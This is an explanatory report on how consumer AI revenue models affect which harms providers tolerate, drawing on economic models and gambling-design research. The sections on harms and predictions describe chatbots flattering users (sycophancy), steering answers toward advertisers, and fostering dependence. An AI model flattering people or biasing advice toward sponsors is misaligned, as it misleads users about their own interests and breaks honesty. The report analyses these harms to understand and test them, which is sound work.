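# How revenue models affect the safety of consumer AI services

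## How consumer AI services earn money, and what it means to tolerate a harm

Consumer AI services are generative AI products that people use in private life, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, image generators, and companion apps, whose main product is a simulated relationship with an AI character. Most are free to try. Their providers earn money from advertising, subscriptions, free tiers that lead to paid ones, and purchases inside the app. A service's revenue model is how it turns use into income. The question is whether the revenue model predictably changes a provider's safety behavior, meaning what the provider does about harm through model training, product design, access limits, monitoring and enforcement. A company funded by advertising might leave different harms in place than one funded by monthly fees.

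In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies that offer consumer AI services to explain how they make money from engagement and what they do to limit harm, especially to children. Engagement is how much people use a service, measured by messages, session length or days active.

A simple comparison between companies can't show how revenue models affect safety, because companies with different revenue models also differ in many other ways. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) notes that OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT, while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, shows none. If a tester found that ChatGPT flattered its users more than Claude did, the cause could be the ads or another difference between the companies. Businesses bring in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, so the two companies have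 different customers to please. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect most of its directors. The companies' legal exposure differs too, since OpenAI was among the seven companies that received the FTC's order and Anthropic was not.

Following one company over time removes some of these differences, but companies rarely change one thing at a time. Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (2026) reports that on August 10, 2026, OpenAI both dropped its limit on free text chats in ChatGPT and gave free users a new default model. If free users fared better or worse afterward, either change could be the cause.

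### The revenue models

The big providers use several revenue models at once, and which one applies depends more on the user's plan than on the company. The most useful thing to know about each model is which user action brings in additional revenue.

Under an advertising model, a business pays the provider to show users a message. ChatGPT's free tier works this way. OpenAI first charged advertisers per thousand views, then added a price per click in May 2026, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By the end of August, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at a later outcome such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore usually earns more when a user acts on an ad. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Now Offer CPC Bidding Between $3 And $5* summarizes a Digiday report that some early bids ran from $3 to $5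 a click.

A flat subscription is a fixed periodic fee that does not rise with use. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, give the examples of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month and ChatGPT Pro at $200. Because providers with this revenue model earn more only when somebody signs up or lets the plan renew, they watch retention, the share of users who come back, or keep paying, after a given time.

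A freemium service gives away a basic version and sells upgrades. Claude, for example, has a restricted free tier and paid plans. Additional revenue comes from free users who decide to pay, and few do. Bisaha (2026) reported for NPR in *A handful of American households pay for AI* that just 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use. According to Sina, about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. A freemium provider therefore needs to make the paid version better than the free one in ways people will pay for. The obvious way is to limit messages on the free version, but a provider can also reserve its stronger models for subscribers or charge to remove ads.

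With in-app purchases, users pay for individual items, often with tokens or gems they have bought in the app. The companion app Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, earns part of its income this way. In its Hong Kong listing document, MiniMax explains that users buy credits in advance and exchange them for virtual items, and that it records the income from a consumable item when the user consumes it. The provider earns more each time a user buys more credits, and unlike the price of a subscription, this spending has no limit unless the provider sets one.

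Most large services combine revenue models. MiniMax lists subscriptions, token purchases and advertising as sources of income from its consumer products, which include Talkie. Members pay a nonrefundable fee upfront, while an ad earns money when a user views or clicks it. OpenAI combines two revenue models in one plan. TechRadar's *ChatGPT may be free to use* reports that ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month and carries ads. When ChatGPT's ads launched, users on the free tier could turn them off by accepting fewer messages a day.

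That last detail comes from *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), which models a monopolist that sets the quality, ads and price of each plan together. Improving a cheaper plan tempts premium subscribers to switch down, so the monopolist has a reason to keep its middle plans mediocre. When it offers plans with some ads alongside plans with none, the middle plans are worse than they would be under pure subscription, and premium subscribers pay more for an ad-free service that is no better. This result is theoretical and assumes there are no rivals to undercut the seller. Still, it suggests that advertising can affect people who never see an ad, so judging a mixed service by one plan alone could be misleading.

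The FTC's list of revenue sources also includes licensing and the use, sharing or sale of user data. Several of the harms below involve user data, but providers usually earn money from it through one of the other sources, for instance by matching ads to conversations.

### What a reply costs

A chatbot has to compute each reply, while a social network can show the same old post to many readers. This computation is called inference, which MiniMax's glossary defines as running a trained model to produce outputs from new user inputs. TechRadar points out that a new user of an AI service can trigger dozens or hundreds of costly computations a day, while a new user of a social network usually adds very little cost.

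The estimated cost of a reply varies greatly with the kind of reply. Harvey (2026), in *ChatGPT's Free Ride Is Over*, estimates that an ordinary ChatGPT answer costs about a third of a cent, a figure that seems to cover only electricity. At that rate, a subscriber paying $20 a month would have to ask about 200 questions a day to use up the fee. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) says that one complex query could cost several dollars, because reasoning models write long chains of hidden text before they answer. That estimate is based on the price Anthropic charged for its Opus 4.6 model, $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), not on Anthropic's costs. Three dollars would buy 120,000 tokens, so the estimate fits only very long stretches of reasoning.

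Heavy use can exceed what a flat fee covers. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a project that used about $100 of a subscription, though a tracking tool valued the usage at more than $2,000. An AI agent was doing mathematics around the clock, and hardly anyone chats that much.

Company accounts give a better sense of the average. In 2023 MiniMax's cost of sales was $1.25 for every dollar of revenue, and more than 90% of that cost was inference. The cost fell to 77 cents per dollar in the first nine months of 2025. Quartr's *H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports a gross margin of 17.9% for the first half of 2026, or 82 cents of cost per dollar. These figures cover MiniMax's business customers as well as its consumer apps, so the cost of a Talkie user can't be calculated from them, but they show that replies are a large expense even for a company that runs its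 own models. An extra hour of chat adds to that expense, and it brings in revenue only if it leads to a click, a purchase, an upgrade or a renewal.

### When a harm counts as tolerated

A tolerated harm is one the provider knows about and could reduce, but leaves in place because reducing it would cost the provider more than it would gain. The costs include lost revenue, engineering time and computing power. The gains include avoided lawsuits, better publicity and users who stay. A harm counts as tolerated only if this balance of costs and gains is the reason it persists.

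Under this definition, a provider does not tolerate a flaw that nobody has found. The definition also excludes a company that declines to run a test for fear of the result, because the company does not strictly know of the harm. A critic could fairly call the definition too narrow on that point.

A harm also doesn't count as tolerated if the provider could not have prevented it. For example, if a user asks for help with a polite letter and then uses it in a fraud, no filter could have detected the fraud from the request.

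The most contested exclusion is harm that a provider accepts because the feature causing it does users more good than harm. A chatbot that discusses medicines will sometimes mislead someone about a dose, but one that refused the subject would leave many more people without help. A fairly good test for telling this apart from toleration is whether the provider would adopt the safety measure if it required no effort and lost no revenue. If so, money was the obstacle, and the provider is tolerating the harm. The exclusion applies if the provider would still refuse because the measure would leave users worse off.

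Every provider tolerates some harm, because at some point it stops adding safeguards, usually when the next one would cost more than it would bring in. Where providers stop, and which harms they tolerate, can differ between revenue models.

Two invented cases show how the definition works. In the first, a companion app sells coins, and its staff test a monthly spending cap on a random tenth of users. In that group, complaints about debt fall by half and revenue falls by 12%, while people use the app as much as before and like it just as much. The managers agree that the cap works but drop it because of the lost revenue, which makes the debt a tolerated harm on any reading of the definition.

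In a second, harder case, a chatbot provider finds that one user in 200 talks to the bot for more than four hours a day and shows signs of dependence. A designer proposes ending every conversation after two hours. But most people who have long conversations say they value them; some are practicing a language, and others are housebound. The provider rejects the limit, explaining in a memo that users would lose something they value and that cancellations would rise.

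A defender of the provider can point to the first reason and a critic to the second, and the memo does not show which one decided the matter. A stronger criticism is that the provider could have offered a reminder, or a limit that users set for themselves, with little inconvenience to the people who were fine. If it knew of that option and declined it to protect its income, it tolerated the harm, even if it was right to reject the two-hour cutoff. Whether a provider tolerated a harm therefore depends on which remedy the harm is weighed against, so a critic who makes the charge has to name the measure the provider declined.

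The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* requires the seven companies to provide almost exactly this evidence. It defines a "Mitigation Measure" as a step designed to make a negative impact rarer or less severe, and its examples include time limits, parental controls and referrals to suicide prevention services. Companies must list the measures they considered or tested, say whether they adopted them, and explain why they rejected any. They must also disclose any link they have drawn between revenue and engagement. Few outsiders see such records, and the FTC promised not to publish confidential commercial information except in aggregate or anonymous form. Outsiders therefore usually have to infer from a company's actions whether it tolerates a particular harm.

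### The harms and who bears them

Six kinds of harm recur in disputes over consumer AI. They differ in who suffers and in what that person can do about it as a customer.

| Harm | Who bears it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending | The user who pays, and often the household | Stop paying, if they still have control over it |
| Dependence | The user, and people close to the user | Leave, though the dependence makes leaving hard |
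| False or flattering advice | The user, and anyone the user's decisions affect | Leave, once they notice the advice was bad |
| Steering toward advertisers | The user, and sellers who did not buy ads | Compare elsewhere, if they suspect anything |
| Sexual content reaching minors | The child | Very little without an adult |
| Abuse of third parties | A person who may never have used the service | Nothing as a customer |

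A paying user who notices a harm can cancel, and the lost fee gives the provider a reason to fix the problem. This incentive is strongest for harms that users can see and dislike. It is weaker for free users, because the provider loses no fee and saves some computing power when they leave. Its incentive to keep them depends on the clicks or upgrades it expects from them.

Users have trouble policing the advice a chatbot gives them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is pleasant, so a person may return to a chatbot for the quality that harms them. Steering is hard to see. Ji and colleagues give the example of a product comparison in which sponsorship favors an item that suits the user less well. The user gets a plausible answer and can't see the one an unsponsored assistant would have given. OpenAI says that ads do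 not influence ChatGPT's answers, so steering in ChatGPT is a possibility to check rather than an established practice.

Dependence can do far more harm than wasting a user's time. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* describes two cases. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, a companion app, alleging that a relationship with one of its chatbots contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a California family has made a similar allegation against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Both companies say they are adding safeguards. These are allegations, and a single death cannot establish the effect of a revenue model. Still, the cases show that families bear part of this harm, and that courts can make it expensive for a company that would otherwise lose only one user's fee.

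Children are bad at protecting their own interests as customers. They may use a free tier, or an account that a parent pays for without seeing the conversations. The FTC asks companies how they decided whether to allow sexual conversations and how common such output is among minors. It also asks for monthly revenue by age group. An investigator could use both sets of figures to check whether a company was earning money from children it said it was protecting.

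Third parties are in the weakest position. A nudify app makes sexualized images of real people from ordinary photographs, and the person in the photograph is not a customer who can cancel a subscription. The paying user may be satisfied, because the abuse is what they paid for. Pressure on the provider then has to come from a court, a regulator, bad publicity, or a company the provider depends on, such as an app store. The argument that a feature's benefits to users outweigh its harm is also much weaker here, because the harm falls on someone else, who never agreed to it.

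## The argument that revenue models change which harms are tolerated

The argument doesn't need greedy or careless managers. It needs only a company whose staff work toward the numbers that bring in money, and it runs in five steps:

1. A provider's revenue depends on some measure of what users do, such as clicks on ads, renewals or coins bought.
2. The provider's staff try to raise that measure.
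3. For some users, the measure rises along with harm.
4. Most of the cost of that harm falls on people outside the company.
5. The provider therefore leaves some harm in place, and which harm it leaves depends on the measure.

If this argument is right, a company that switched from subscriptions to advertising would tolerate different harms even if the same people stayed in charge.

### How well the steps hold up

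The link between revenue and users can be loose. Anthropic gets most of its money from businesses, and a startup can run a consumer app at a loss for years on its investors' money. A defender of the argument could reply that investors are paying for future revenue, so whatever that revenue will depend on still matters. But investors in a young company may mostly watch how fast it gains users, so two startups might both pursue user growth even if one plans to sell ads and the other subscriptions.

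A similar problem arises inside the company. Renewals take months, so managers at a subscription service may judge a product team by a measure that is available sooner. Teams can choose between designs with an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. A two-week test can measure how many messages users send, but not whether they will still be paying in a year. If the team keeps whichever version gets more messages, a subscription service will pursue engagement much as an ad-funded one would. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, because the harm would remain and the revenue model would not explain it.

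Harm raises the measure for only some users. *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging* (Bhargava, 2023) models a free platform that can make itself more addictive, which leads some users to spend more time there and the rest to cut back or leave. In an example that uses the paper's formulas with invented values, a fifth of the public is susceptible. Doubling the addictiveness cuts the audience from 80% of the public to 50%, and revenue peaks in between, when the audience is 60%. The platform stops well short of the most addictive design because it would lose too many people. The model partly builds in the choice of some addictiveness, since its formula gives no ad revenue to a platform with no addictive features.

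The argument requires that removing the harmful feature would lower the measure, and there is also some experimental evidence for this step. *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) cites a field experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic content increased engagement. A correlation between heavy use and distress would be weaker evidence, because unhappy people may use a service more.

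Courts can make a company pay for much of the harm its product causes, and a scandal can drive away customers who were never harmed. Liability may even explain safety behavior better than revenue models do. But a lawsuit requires a serious injury traceable to the product, and a person who takes slightly worse advice from a flattering chatbot for two years will probably never sue. The claim that outsiders bear the losses is therefore weakest for deaths and strongest for small harms spread over many people.

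Even if a provider leaves a harm in place, the harm may not depend much on the revenue model. Clicks, renewals and coin purchases all require users to come back. If flattery brings them back, every revenue model rewards it, and switching models would do little to reduce it. The argument is stronger for harms that produce some kinds of income but not others, such as steering users toward advertisers.

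### When a harmful feature pays

A provider that cared only about profit would keep a harmful feature if the added revenue exceeded the company's own costs from the harm, including lawsuits, refunds, bad publicity and lost customers. This means the average cost to the company per harmed person would have to be less than the added revenue divided by the number of people harmed.

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has one million users and a feature that harms 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, in a month. If the chatbot carries ads and the feature brings in an extra $0.50 per user, or $500,000 in total, the threshold is $5,000 per harmed person.

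Now suppose the same chatbot has no ads and charges $20 a month. The feature raises revenue only by cutting monthly cancellations by 0.2 percentage points, since it earns nothing from people who would have renewed anyway. The lower cancellation rate keeps 2,000 subscribers and $40,000 in fees, so the threshold is $400.

Whether this difference matters depends on how much the harm actually costs the company. If each harmed person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $2 million in court, the expected cost is $2,000 per harmed person, so the ad-funded company keeps the feature and the subscription company drops it. At $100 both would keep it, and at $10,000 both would drop it. Revenue models should therefore matter least when a harm costs the company either almost nothing or a very large amount.

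The company's cost can be far smaller than the damage. If the feature does $50,000 of damage to each of 100 people, the total is $5 million, ten times what even the ad-funded company earns from it.

The example makes subscriptions look better than it should because it counts only one month's fee. If the 2,000 subscribers who would have canceled stay for a year, they pay $480,000, and the threshold rises to $4,800, which almost closes the gap between ads and subscriptions. A more careful calculation would subtract the cost of computing their replies, which would widen the gap again somewhat.

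The same rule applies to partial fixes. Suppose a warning would protect 50 of the 100 people but cost the ad-funded company $50,000 in revenue. The warning pays for itself if each harmed person costs the company more than $1,000. If each costs $2,000, a profit-seeking company would keep the feature and add the warning. Such fixes become much more expensive when a small share of users accounts for much of the spending, as can happen in gambling, because those users may also be the ones who need protection.

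### Models of social media

Economists have formalized several versions of the argument, and not all of their models count against advertising. In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) model how strictly a profit-maximizing social media platform would moderate posts. They rank users from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. In their model, extreme users get the most out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform picks a cutoff and removes all posts above it, which drives out the most extreme users but makes the site more pleasant for mild ones. An ad-funded platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it maximizes the number of users, while a subscription platform maximizes the fee multiplied by the number of subscribers.

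When users care much more about reading than posting, both platforms moderate, and the subscription platform is stricter. If *v* is the value of reading a site with nothing objectionable on it, the ad-funded platform removes posts more extreme than √(2*v*), and the subscription platform removes those more extreme than √(2*v*/3). With *v* at 0.24, the cutoffs are about 0.69 and 0.40. The ad-funded platform removes just enough that even the mildest user is willing to join. The subscription platform removes more because it can charge the remaining users more for a cleaner site.

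When users care somewhat more about posting, the order reverses. The ad-funded platform still moderates, but the subscription platform removes nothing, because its fee has already put off the mild users and those who remain mind extreme posts less. Subscription platforms therefore end up with either the mildest content or the most extreme.

In a rough check of 103 platforms, Liu and colleagues found only two that did not moderate, both funded mainly by subscriptions. Ad-funded platforms tended to have looser written policies than subscription platforms. Both findings fit the model, but the first rests on just two platforms, and the second on written policies, which may differ from what moderators do.

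The model also gives reason to doubt platforms that blame poor moderation on a lack of better filters. An ad-funded platform may prefer an inaccurate filter even if a better one is free, because the filter's mistakes let some extreme users stay and add to the audience. A subscription platform always prefers the better filter, but when it moderates, it removes more than would be best for users as a whole, while the ad-funded platform removes too little.

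Advertisers in that model simply pay for users. Madio and Quinn give them a reputation to protect. Brand safety is advertisers' wish not to appear beside harmful or embarrassing content, and it gives an ad-funded platform a reason to remove such content. But if users enjoy the content, removing it shrinks the audience that advertisers are paying to reach. In the simplest version of the model, stricter moderation attracts advertisers only if

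λ > *r*φ

where λ is an advertiser's reputational loss from unsafe content, *r* is its revenue from each user who sees the ad, and φ is how much users enjoy the unsafe content. If users dislike it, φ is negative and the condition always holds. If users like it enough and advertisers don't much mind, the platform moderates nothing.

The blogging platform Tumblr banned pornography in late 2018 so that ads would not appear beside it, and then lost nearly 30% of its traffic. Big brands left YouTube because of the videos their ads appeared beside, and the company tightened its rules. According to a study by Andres and colleagues that Madio and Quinn cite, video makers responded by putting more of their effort into Patreon, where fans pay by subscription. Pressure from advertisers may therefore move some content to paid services without getting rid of it.

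An ad-funded platform can also moderate too much. In the model, this happens when users hardly care about the unsafe content and advertisers care a lot. The platform tends to moderate too little when users strongly dislike the content, because a safer site would attract more ads, which users also dislike. Stronger competition for users tends to loosen moderation. These comparisons count only the effects on the platform, its advertisers and its users, so they leave out harm to other people, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has sexualized.

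Both models concern what platforms allow other people to post. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, study the design of the service itself. In their model, a more addictive service is less worth joining, but each additional minute on it is more tempting to those who have joined. A free platform earns in proportion to the time users spend. A paid platform charges a price that doesn't depend on time spent, so it gains nothing from addictiveness and sets the level of addictiveness to zero.

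Users can be better off with free services even when paid ones are less addictive. In one of the paper's examples, the value of a service is 1 − e^−(*a* − *d*), where *a* is the time spent and *d* is the addictiveness. Suppose two platforms compete for a user who has one unit of time to divide between them. If both are free, they raise *d* to about 0.17 and the user gets a benefit of 0.56. If both charge, *d* stays at zero and the services are worth 0.79 in total, but the user pays 0.31 in fees and is left with 0.48. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free platforms leave the user better off whenever at least two platforms compete for a fixed amount of time.

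Competition does not reliably reduce addictiveness, either. A lone free platform that already has all of a user's spare time has no reason to become more addictive. Once a rival appears, each platform can take time from the other by becoming more addictive. If making a service addictive is expensive enough, the platforms would earn more by agreeing to a limit.

Users in this model are rational and know how addictive a service is before they join. This leaves out people who misjudge the risk, whom the argument is mostly about. The result for paid services also depends on the price being unrelated to use, so it would not hold for an app that sells coins during a chat, and it may not hold for a monthly plan if attached users are more likely to renew.

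### What changes with a chatbot

A social media post can offend thousands of readers, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who asked for it. In the model of Liu and colleagues, mild users leave an extreme platform. They would have no reason to leave a chatbot because a stranger was having a sexual conversation with it. Advertisers are also less exposed, since a conversation can embarrass them only if somebody publishes it. Concern for brand safety should therefore limit harms that are obvious in a screenshot more than it limits dependence, which may look like an ordinary friendly chat. An image generator that posts its pictures to a public feed is closer to social media.

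Ichihashi and Kim treat a user's time as income for the platform, but a chatbot's replies cost the provider money, and many of its advertisers pay only for clicks or purchases. Someone who talks about loneliness for four hours a night may cost the provider a lot and click on nothing, so advertising gives the provider less reason to encourage that habit than it would give a video site.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* models an AI service that decides whether to show an ad in each reply, taking computing costs into account. Only replies with ads earn money immediately, but ads make users more likely to leave. Replies without ads build up what the paper calls AI experience, which keeps people using the service and eventually leads them to subscribe. In this model, the service should show an ad only if the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out.

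For example, suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, costs $10 a month to serve and never cancels. If the company values each month's income 5% less than the previous month's, that subscriber is worth $200. An ad-free reply that raises a user's chance of subscribing by 1 in 5,000 is then worth 4 cents. An ad that pays $3 a click and gets one click per 100 showings earns 3 cents per showing, so the service leaves it out. If the ad gets one click per 50 showings, it earns 6 cents per showing, and the service includes it.

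Stronger rivals push the service toward ad-free replies, because users annoyed by ads can leave. In a simulation with 500 users, showing ads on every reply raised early revenue but drove people away and slowed subscription growth. That result follows largely from the assumption that ads repel people and ad-free replies attract them. More importantly for safety, the model has no term for harm. A lonely user who becomes dependent on ad-free replies builds up AI experience like anyone else, so the model counts the dependence as a success.

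Ji and colleagues, whose model of mixed plans predicts mediocre middle tiers, also find a strong argument for advertising. A seller that relies only on subscriptions ignores people who would pay little, because a good cheap plan would tempt its premium customers to switch down. Ad revenue can make those people worth serving. In one of their examples, the half of users who care least about quality get no useful service when the seller offers only subscriptions. Once the seller adds ads, half of that group gets useful service. About 42% of all users end up better off, and a third, including the ad-free subscribers, end up worse off.

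A limit on ads can sometimes benefit consumers more than either a ban or no limit. In another example, consumers' total benefit is 0.049 when the limit is 78% of the maximum ad load, compared with 0.042 under a ban and 0.032 with no limit. This example is extreme because it assumes that the maximum ad load destroys 90% of the service's value. If some users get no useful service even with unlimited ads, restricting ads slightly makes consumers worse off overall.

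Harm appears in this model only as a loss of quality, such as when sponsorship worsens a recommendation or users hold back information because they don't trust the service. It therefore applies to steering but not to debt or dependence. None of the six models includes a small group of users who suffer serious harm while the rest are unharmed. The decision rule covers that case, but only for a company whose costs are known.

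### What the argument predicts

The predictions below combine the decision rule with the parts of the models that seem to apply to AI services. Each entry describes the pressure on a provider to leave a harm in place, before accounting for liability, public opinion and the company's own values.

| Harm | Advertising | Flat subscription | Freemium | In-app purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Weak inside the app | Weak, apart from forgotten renewals | Moderate, through pressure to upgrade | Strong |
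| Dependence | Strong if ads pay by the view, weaker if they pay by the click | Moderate, since attachment brings renewals but heavy use is costly | Moderate, since attachment sells upgrades | Strong if the app sells affection or more time |
| False or flattering advice | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Steering toward advertisers | Strong | None | None, unless the free tier has ads | None, unless the app also has ads |
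| Sexual content reaching minors | Weak if advertisers are likely to find out | Moderate, though needing a card keeps some children out | Strong if the content draws free users toward paying | Strong if children can buy coins |
| Abuse of third parties | Weak if advertisers are likely to find out | Strong if people subscribe for the feature | Strong if the feature sells upgrades | Strong if each image costs coins |

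Advertising ranks worst in the table for steering and best for abuse of third parties, so a test of the argument should start with those two harms. Flattering advice is a poor test because every revenue model depends on people coming back. The table would be wrong about flattery if it differed greatly between revenue models.

The most natural way to test this argument is to study a company that changes its revenue model. Researchers could ask its chatbot the same questions before and after it introduced ads, then compare the answers. Companies rarely change one thing at a time, so the test would be more informative if the company introduced ads in some countries first, because users elsewhere would get the other changes without the ads.

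Comparing plans within one company holds its values and most of its legal risks constant. Outside testers can send identical requests to a free account and a paid one and compare the replies. Differences in how users fare are harder to interpret, because people who pay may already have been heavier users. The ad-free plan is also an imperfect baseline, since Ji and colleagues predict that introducing ads raises its price.

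It is hard to tell from comparing a few companies whether their revenue models affect which harms they tolerate. Comparing dozens of services would be more useful, particularly if they included small companies that have similar products and legal exposure but charge differently. Even then, the features might explain the revenue model, because a company that wants to offer risky features may choose subscriptions to avoid advertisers' objections.

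Experiments can establish cause and effect more firmly. A researcher could buy subscriptions for a random half of a group of free users, or a company could randomly vary the number of ads. These experiments would show how people respond to a plan, but not how a company might redesign the whole product if it depended entirely on that plan's revenue. The best evidence that a company tolerates a harm would be its own records showing that it dropped an effective safeguard to protect its revenue.

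## What gambling design shows about revenue from people who lose control

Gambling companies earn money from each bet, much as an app does each time a user buys coins, and some of their most profitable customers have lost control of their gambling. Researchers have studied gambling for far longer than consumer AI, so it is useful for checking whether revenue and harm can rise together. Most of the evidence comes from slot machines and their online versions.

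The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did years of fieldwork in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012), interviewing heavy gamblers and people who designed the machines. Many of the gamblers told her that they played more to stay in the "machine zone", a trance in which they stopped noticing time, money and other people, than to win. The designers wanted longer play, so they tried to reduce anything that interrupted it, including discomfort from the seats and the need to feed in coins. Schüll's fieldwork is good evidence of what designers were trying to do, but it can't show how much each feature contributed to the harm, because a machine combines many features and the gamblers had chosen to play it.

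### Experiments on machine design

Slot machines, the standard example of a variable reward, pay out after an unpredictable number of bets. This unpredictability is the most famous explanation of why people keep playing, but there is little direct evidence for it from gambling machines, because nearly all of them are unpredictable and experimenters have nothing to compare them with. Much of the support comes from animal experiments. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, trained pigeons to peck for food that arrived at random, about one time in five. After the food stopped, the birds pecked another 570 to 780 times on average, depending on the condition. But no birds in the experiment had learned to expect food at regular intervals, so it can't show how much of this persistence came from the unpredictability.

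A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. The player can't use it to predict the next spin. Some machines show near misses much more often than they would occur by chance, according to an analysis of manufacturers' design documents cited in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani et al., 2017). Manufacturers evidently think near misses are good for business, but experimenters disagree about whether they keep people playing.

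In one widely cited experiment, Kassinove and Schare gave players near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then stopped all wins. After that, the 30% group made about 10 further bets, while the other groups made about 6 or 7. Pisklak and colleagues point out that a few very persistent players could have produced this difference, and that a later team failed to reproduce the pattern. In another well-known experiment, nine of the 12 near misses came just before a win, so players had a good reason to continue after a near miss.

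Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test, for which they recruited 296 students. The wins stopped after 300 spins, and the researchers analyzed the 178 students who kept playing past that point. Students who saw extra near misses did not play significantly longer than students who saw extra losses of another kind.

Palmer et al. (2023) found clearer effects in a series of preregistered experiments, whose predictions were published in advance. Each experiment had between 148 and 172 participants, who played an online slot machine on which a third of spins were near misses. After a near miss, players felt more motivated to continue, started the next spin sooner and bet more than after an ordinary loss. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) reports that players rated near misses as more pleasant than other losses, which reversed an older finding. FORRT's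 *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* lists a scratch-card experiment as a replication with mixed results. In that experiment, near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought. Near misses therefore seem to affect a player's mood and next bet more reliably than how long the player keeps playing.

The evidence is stronger for losses presented as wins. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays winning sounds and animations. Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 11 of which dealt with such losses. Five of those 11 found that players overestimated how often they had won.

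Sound is part of the reason players mistake these losses for wins. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020), a negative sound made players respond to them more as they would to other losses. Changing a sound takes almost no engineering, so a company that knew about this effect and kept the winning sounds would probably be protecting either its revenue or its customers' fun. The second motive is plausible, because most players in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* preferred to play with winning sounds.

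Faster play lets a person lose more money per hour and may also weaken self-control. Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self control even among non problem gamblers* (2020) describes an experiment in which faster games impaired self-control even in people without gambling problems, although they felt in control throughout.

*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviews nine experiments and finds mixed evidence on how speed of play affects spending. In a Danish experiment, 60% of the 15 pathological gamblers kept playing a machine with a two-second cycle until the researchers told them to stop, compared with 7% of the 15 other gamblers. In the largest study, of 779 people in real Australian gambling venues, slowing machines from 3.5 to 5 seconds per spin had no significant effect on time spent, bets placed or money lost.

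Much slower play seems to reduce gambling. In *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues gave 1,002 experienced British players £4 each and limited some of them to one spin a minute. Those players gambled less in total because they made fewer spins and did not compensate with larger bets. The test was limited because players were betting a small sum that was not their own, but the sample was much larger than in most earlier laboratory work.

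Designers can also remove the moments when a player might stop. Harris and Griffiths describe English arcade players who made up to 100 plays in 10 minutes, apparently playing automatically until a feature of the machine required a decision. They also cite experiments in which a forced five-second pause between bets eliminated the usual difference in persistence between problem gamblers and other people. The pause may have given players time to think, or only made the game duller.

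Norway created a stopping point nationwide when it banned gambling machines from accepting banknotes. A study cited by Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023) in *Gambling consumption and harm* found that adolescents then gambled less often and fewer had gambling problems.

### How much revenue comes from people with gambling problems

Estimates of the share of revenue that comes from people with gambling problems range from under a fifth to over 70%, depending on the product and how researchers measure spending. Kesaite and colleagues reviewed six studies, all of which found that these people account for far more than their share of revenue. In one study, people with gambling problems made up 2.8% of the sample but 18.8% of the spending. In another, which used a gambling company's account records, they accounted for over 70% of the revenue from online casino games.

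Some of this variation reflects real differences between games. The studies suggest that people with gambling problems account for a larger share of spending on fast, continuous games such as slots than on lotteries, so an average for all gambling will be lower than a figure for slots. The rest may come from differences in method. Surveys depend on people remembering and admitting their losses. Account records are exact, but they cover only one company's customers, and researchers still need a questionnaire to identify those with a gambling problem. Some studies also count people at moderate risk, which raises the share they report.

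High spending and gambling problems overlap only partly. In the study that produced the 18.8% figure, the top 4.2% of spenders accounted for half of all spending, and 29% of that group had gambling problems. More than half of the people with gambling problems were outside the group. A limit on only the biggest spenders would therefore miss many people who need help, and many of the people it restricted would have no gambling problem.

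Researchers also disagree about how risk rises with spending. Several studies found that risk stays low until spending is high, then climbs steeply. Kesaite and colleagues warn that this pattern can appear when researchers group spending into uneven bands. Two studies that avoided this problem found either that risk rises steadily with losses or that it rises fastest when losses are low. If these findings are right, moderate spenders also bear much of the harm.

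### What a spending cap costs

Spending concentration, the share of revenue that comes from the few users who spend most, matters for safety. Suppose an app has 1,000 users. Each month, 950 of them pay nothing, 45 spend $10 each and five spend $400 each. Those five bring in $2,000 of the app's $2,450 monthly revenue, or 82%.

A monthly cap of $100 per user would cut the spending of those five to a combined $500 and reduce the app's revenue by 61%. To replace the lost $1,500, the app would need another 150 users spending $10 each, more than three times as many as it has now.

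A service with 50 subscribers at $20 a month would lose no revenue from the same cap, because nobody pays more than $20. Even if the managers of both services cared equally about debt, those at the other service would have a much stronger reason to reject the cap.

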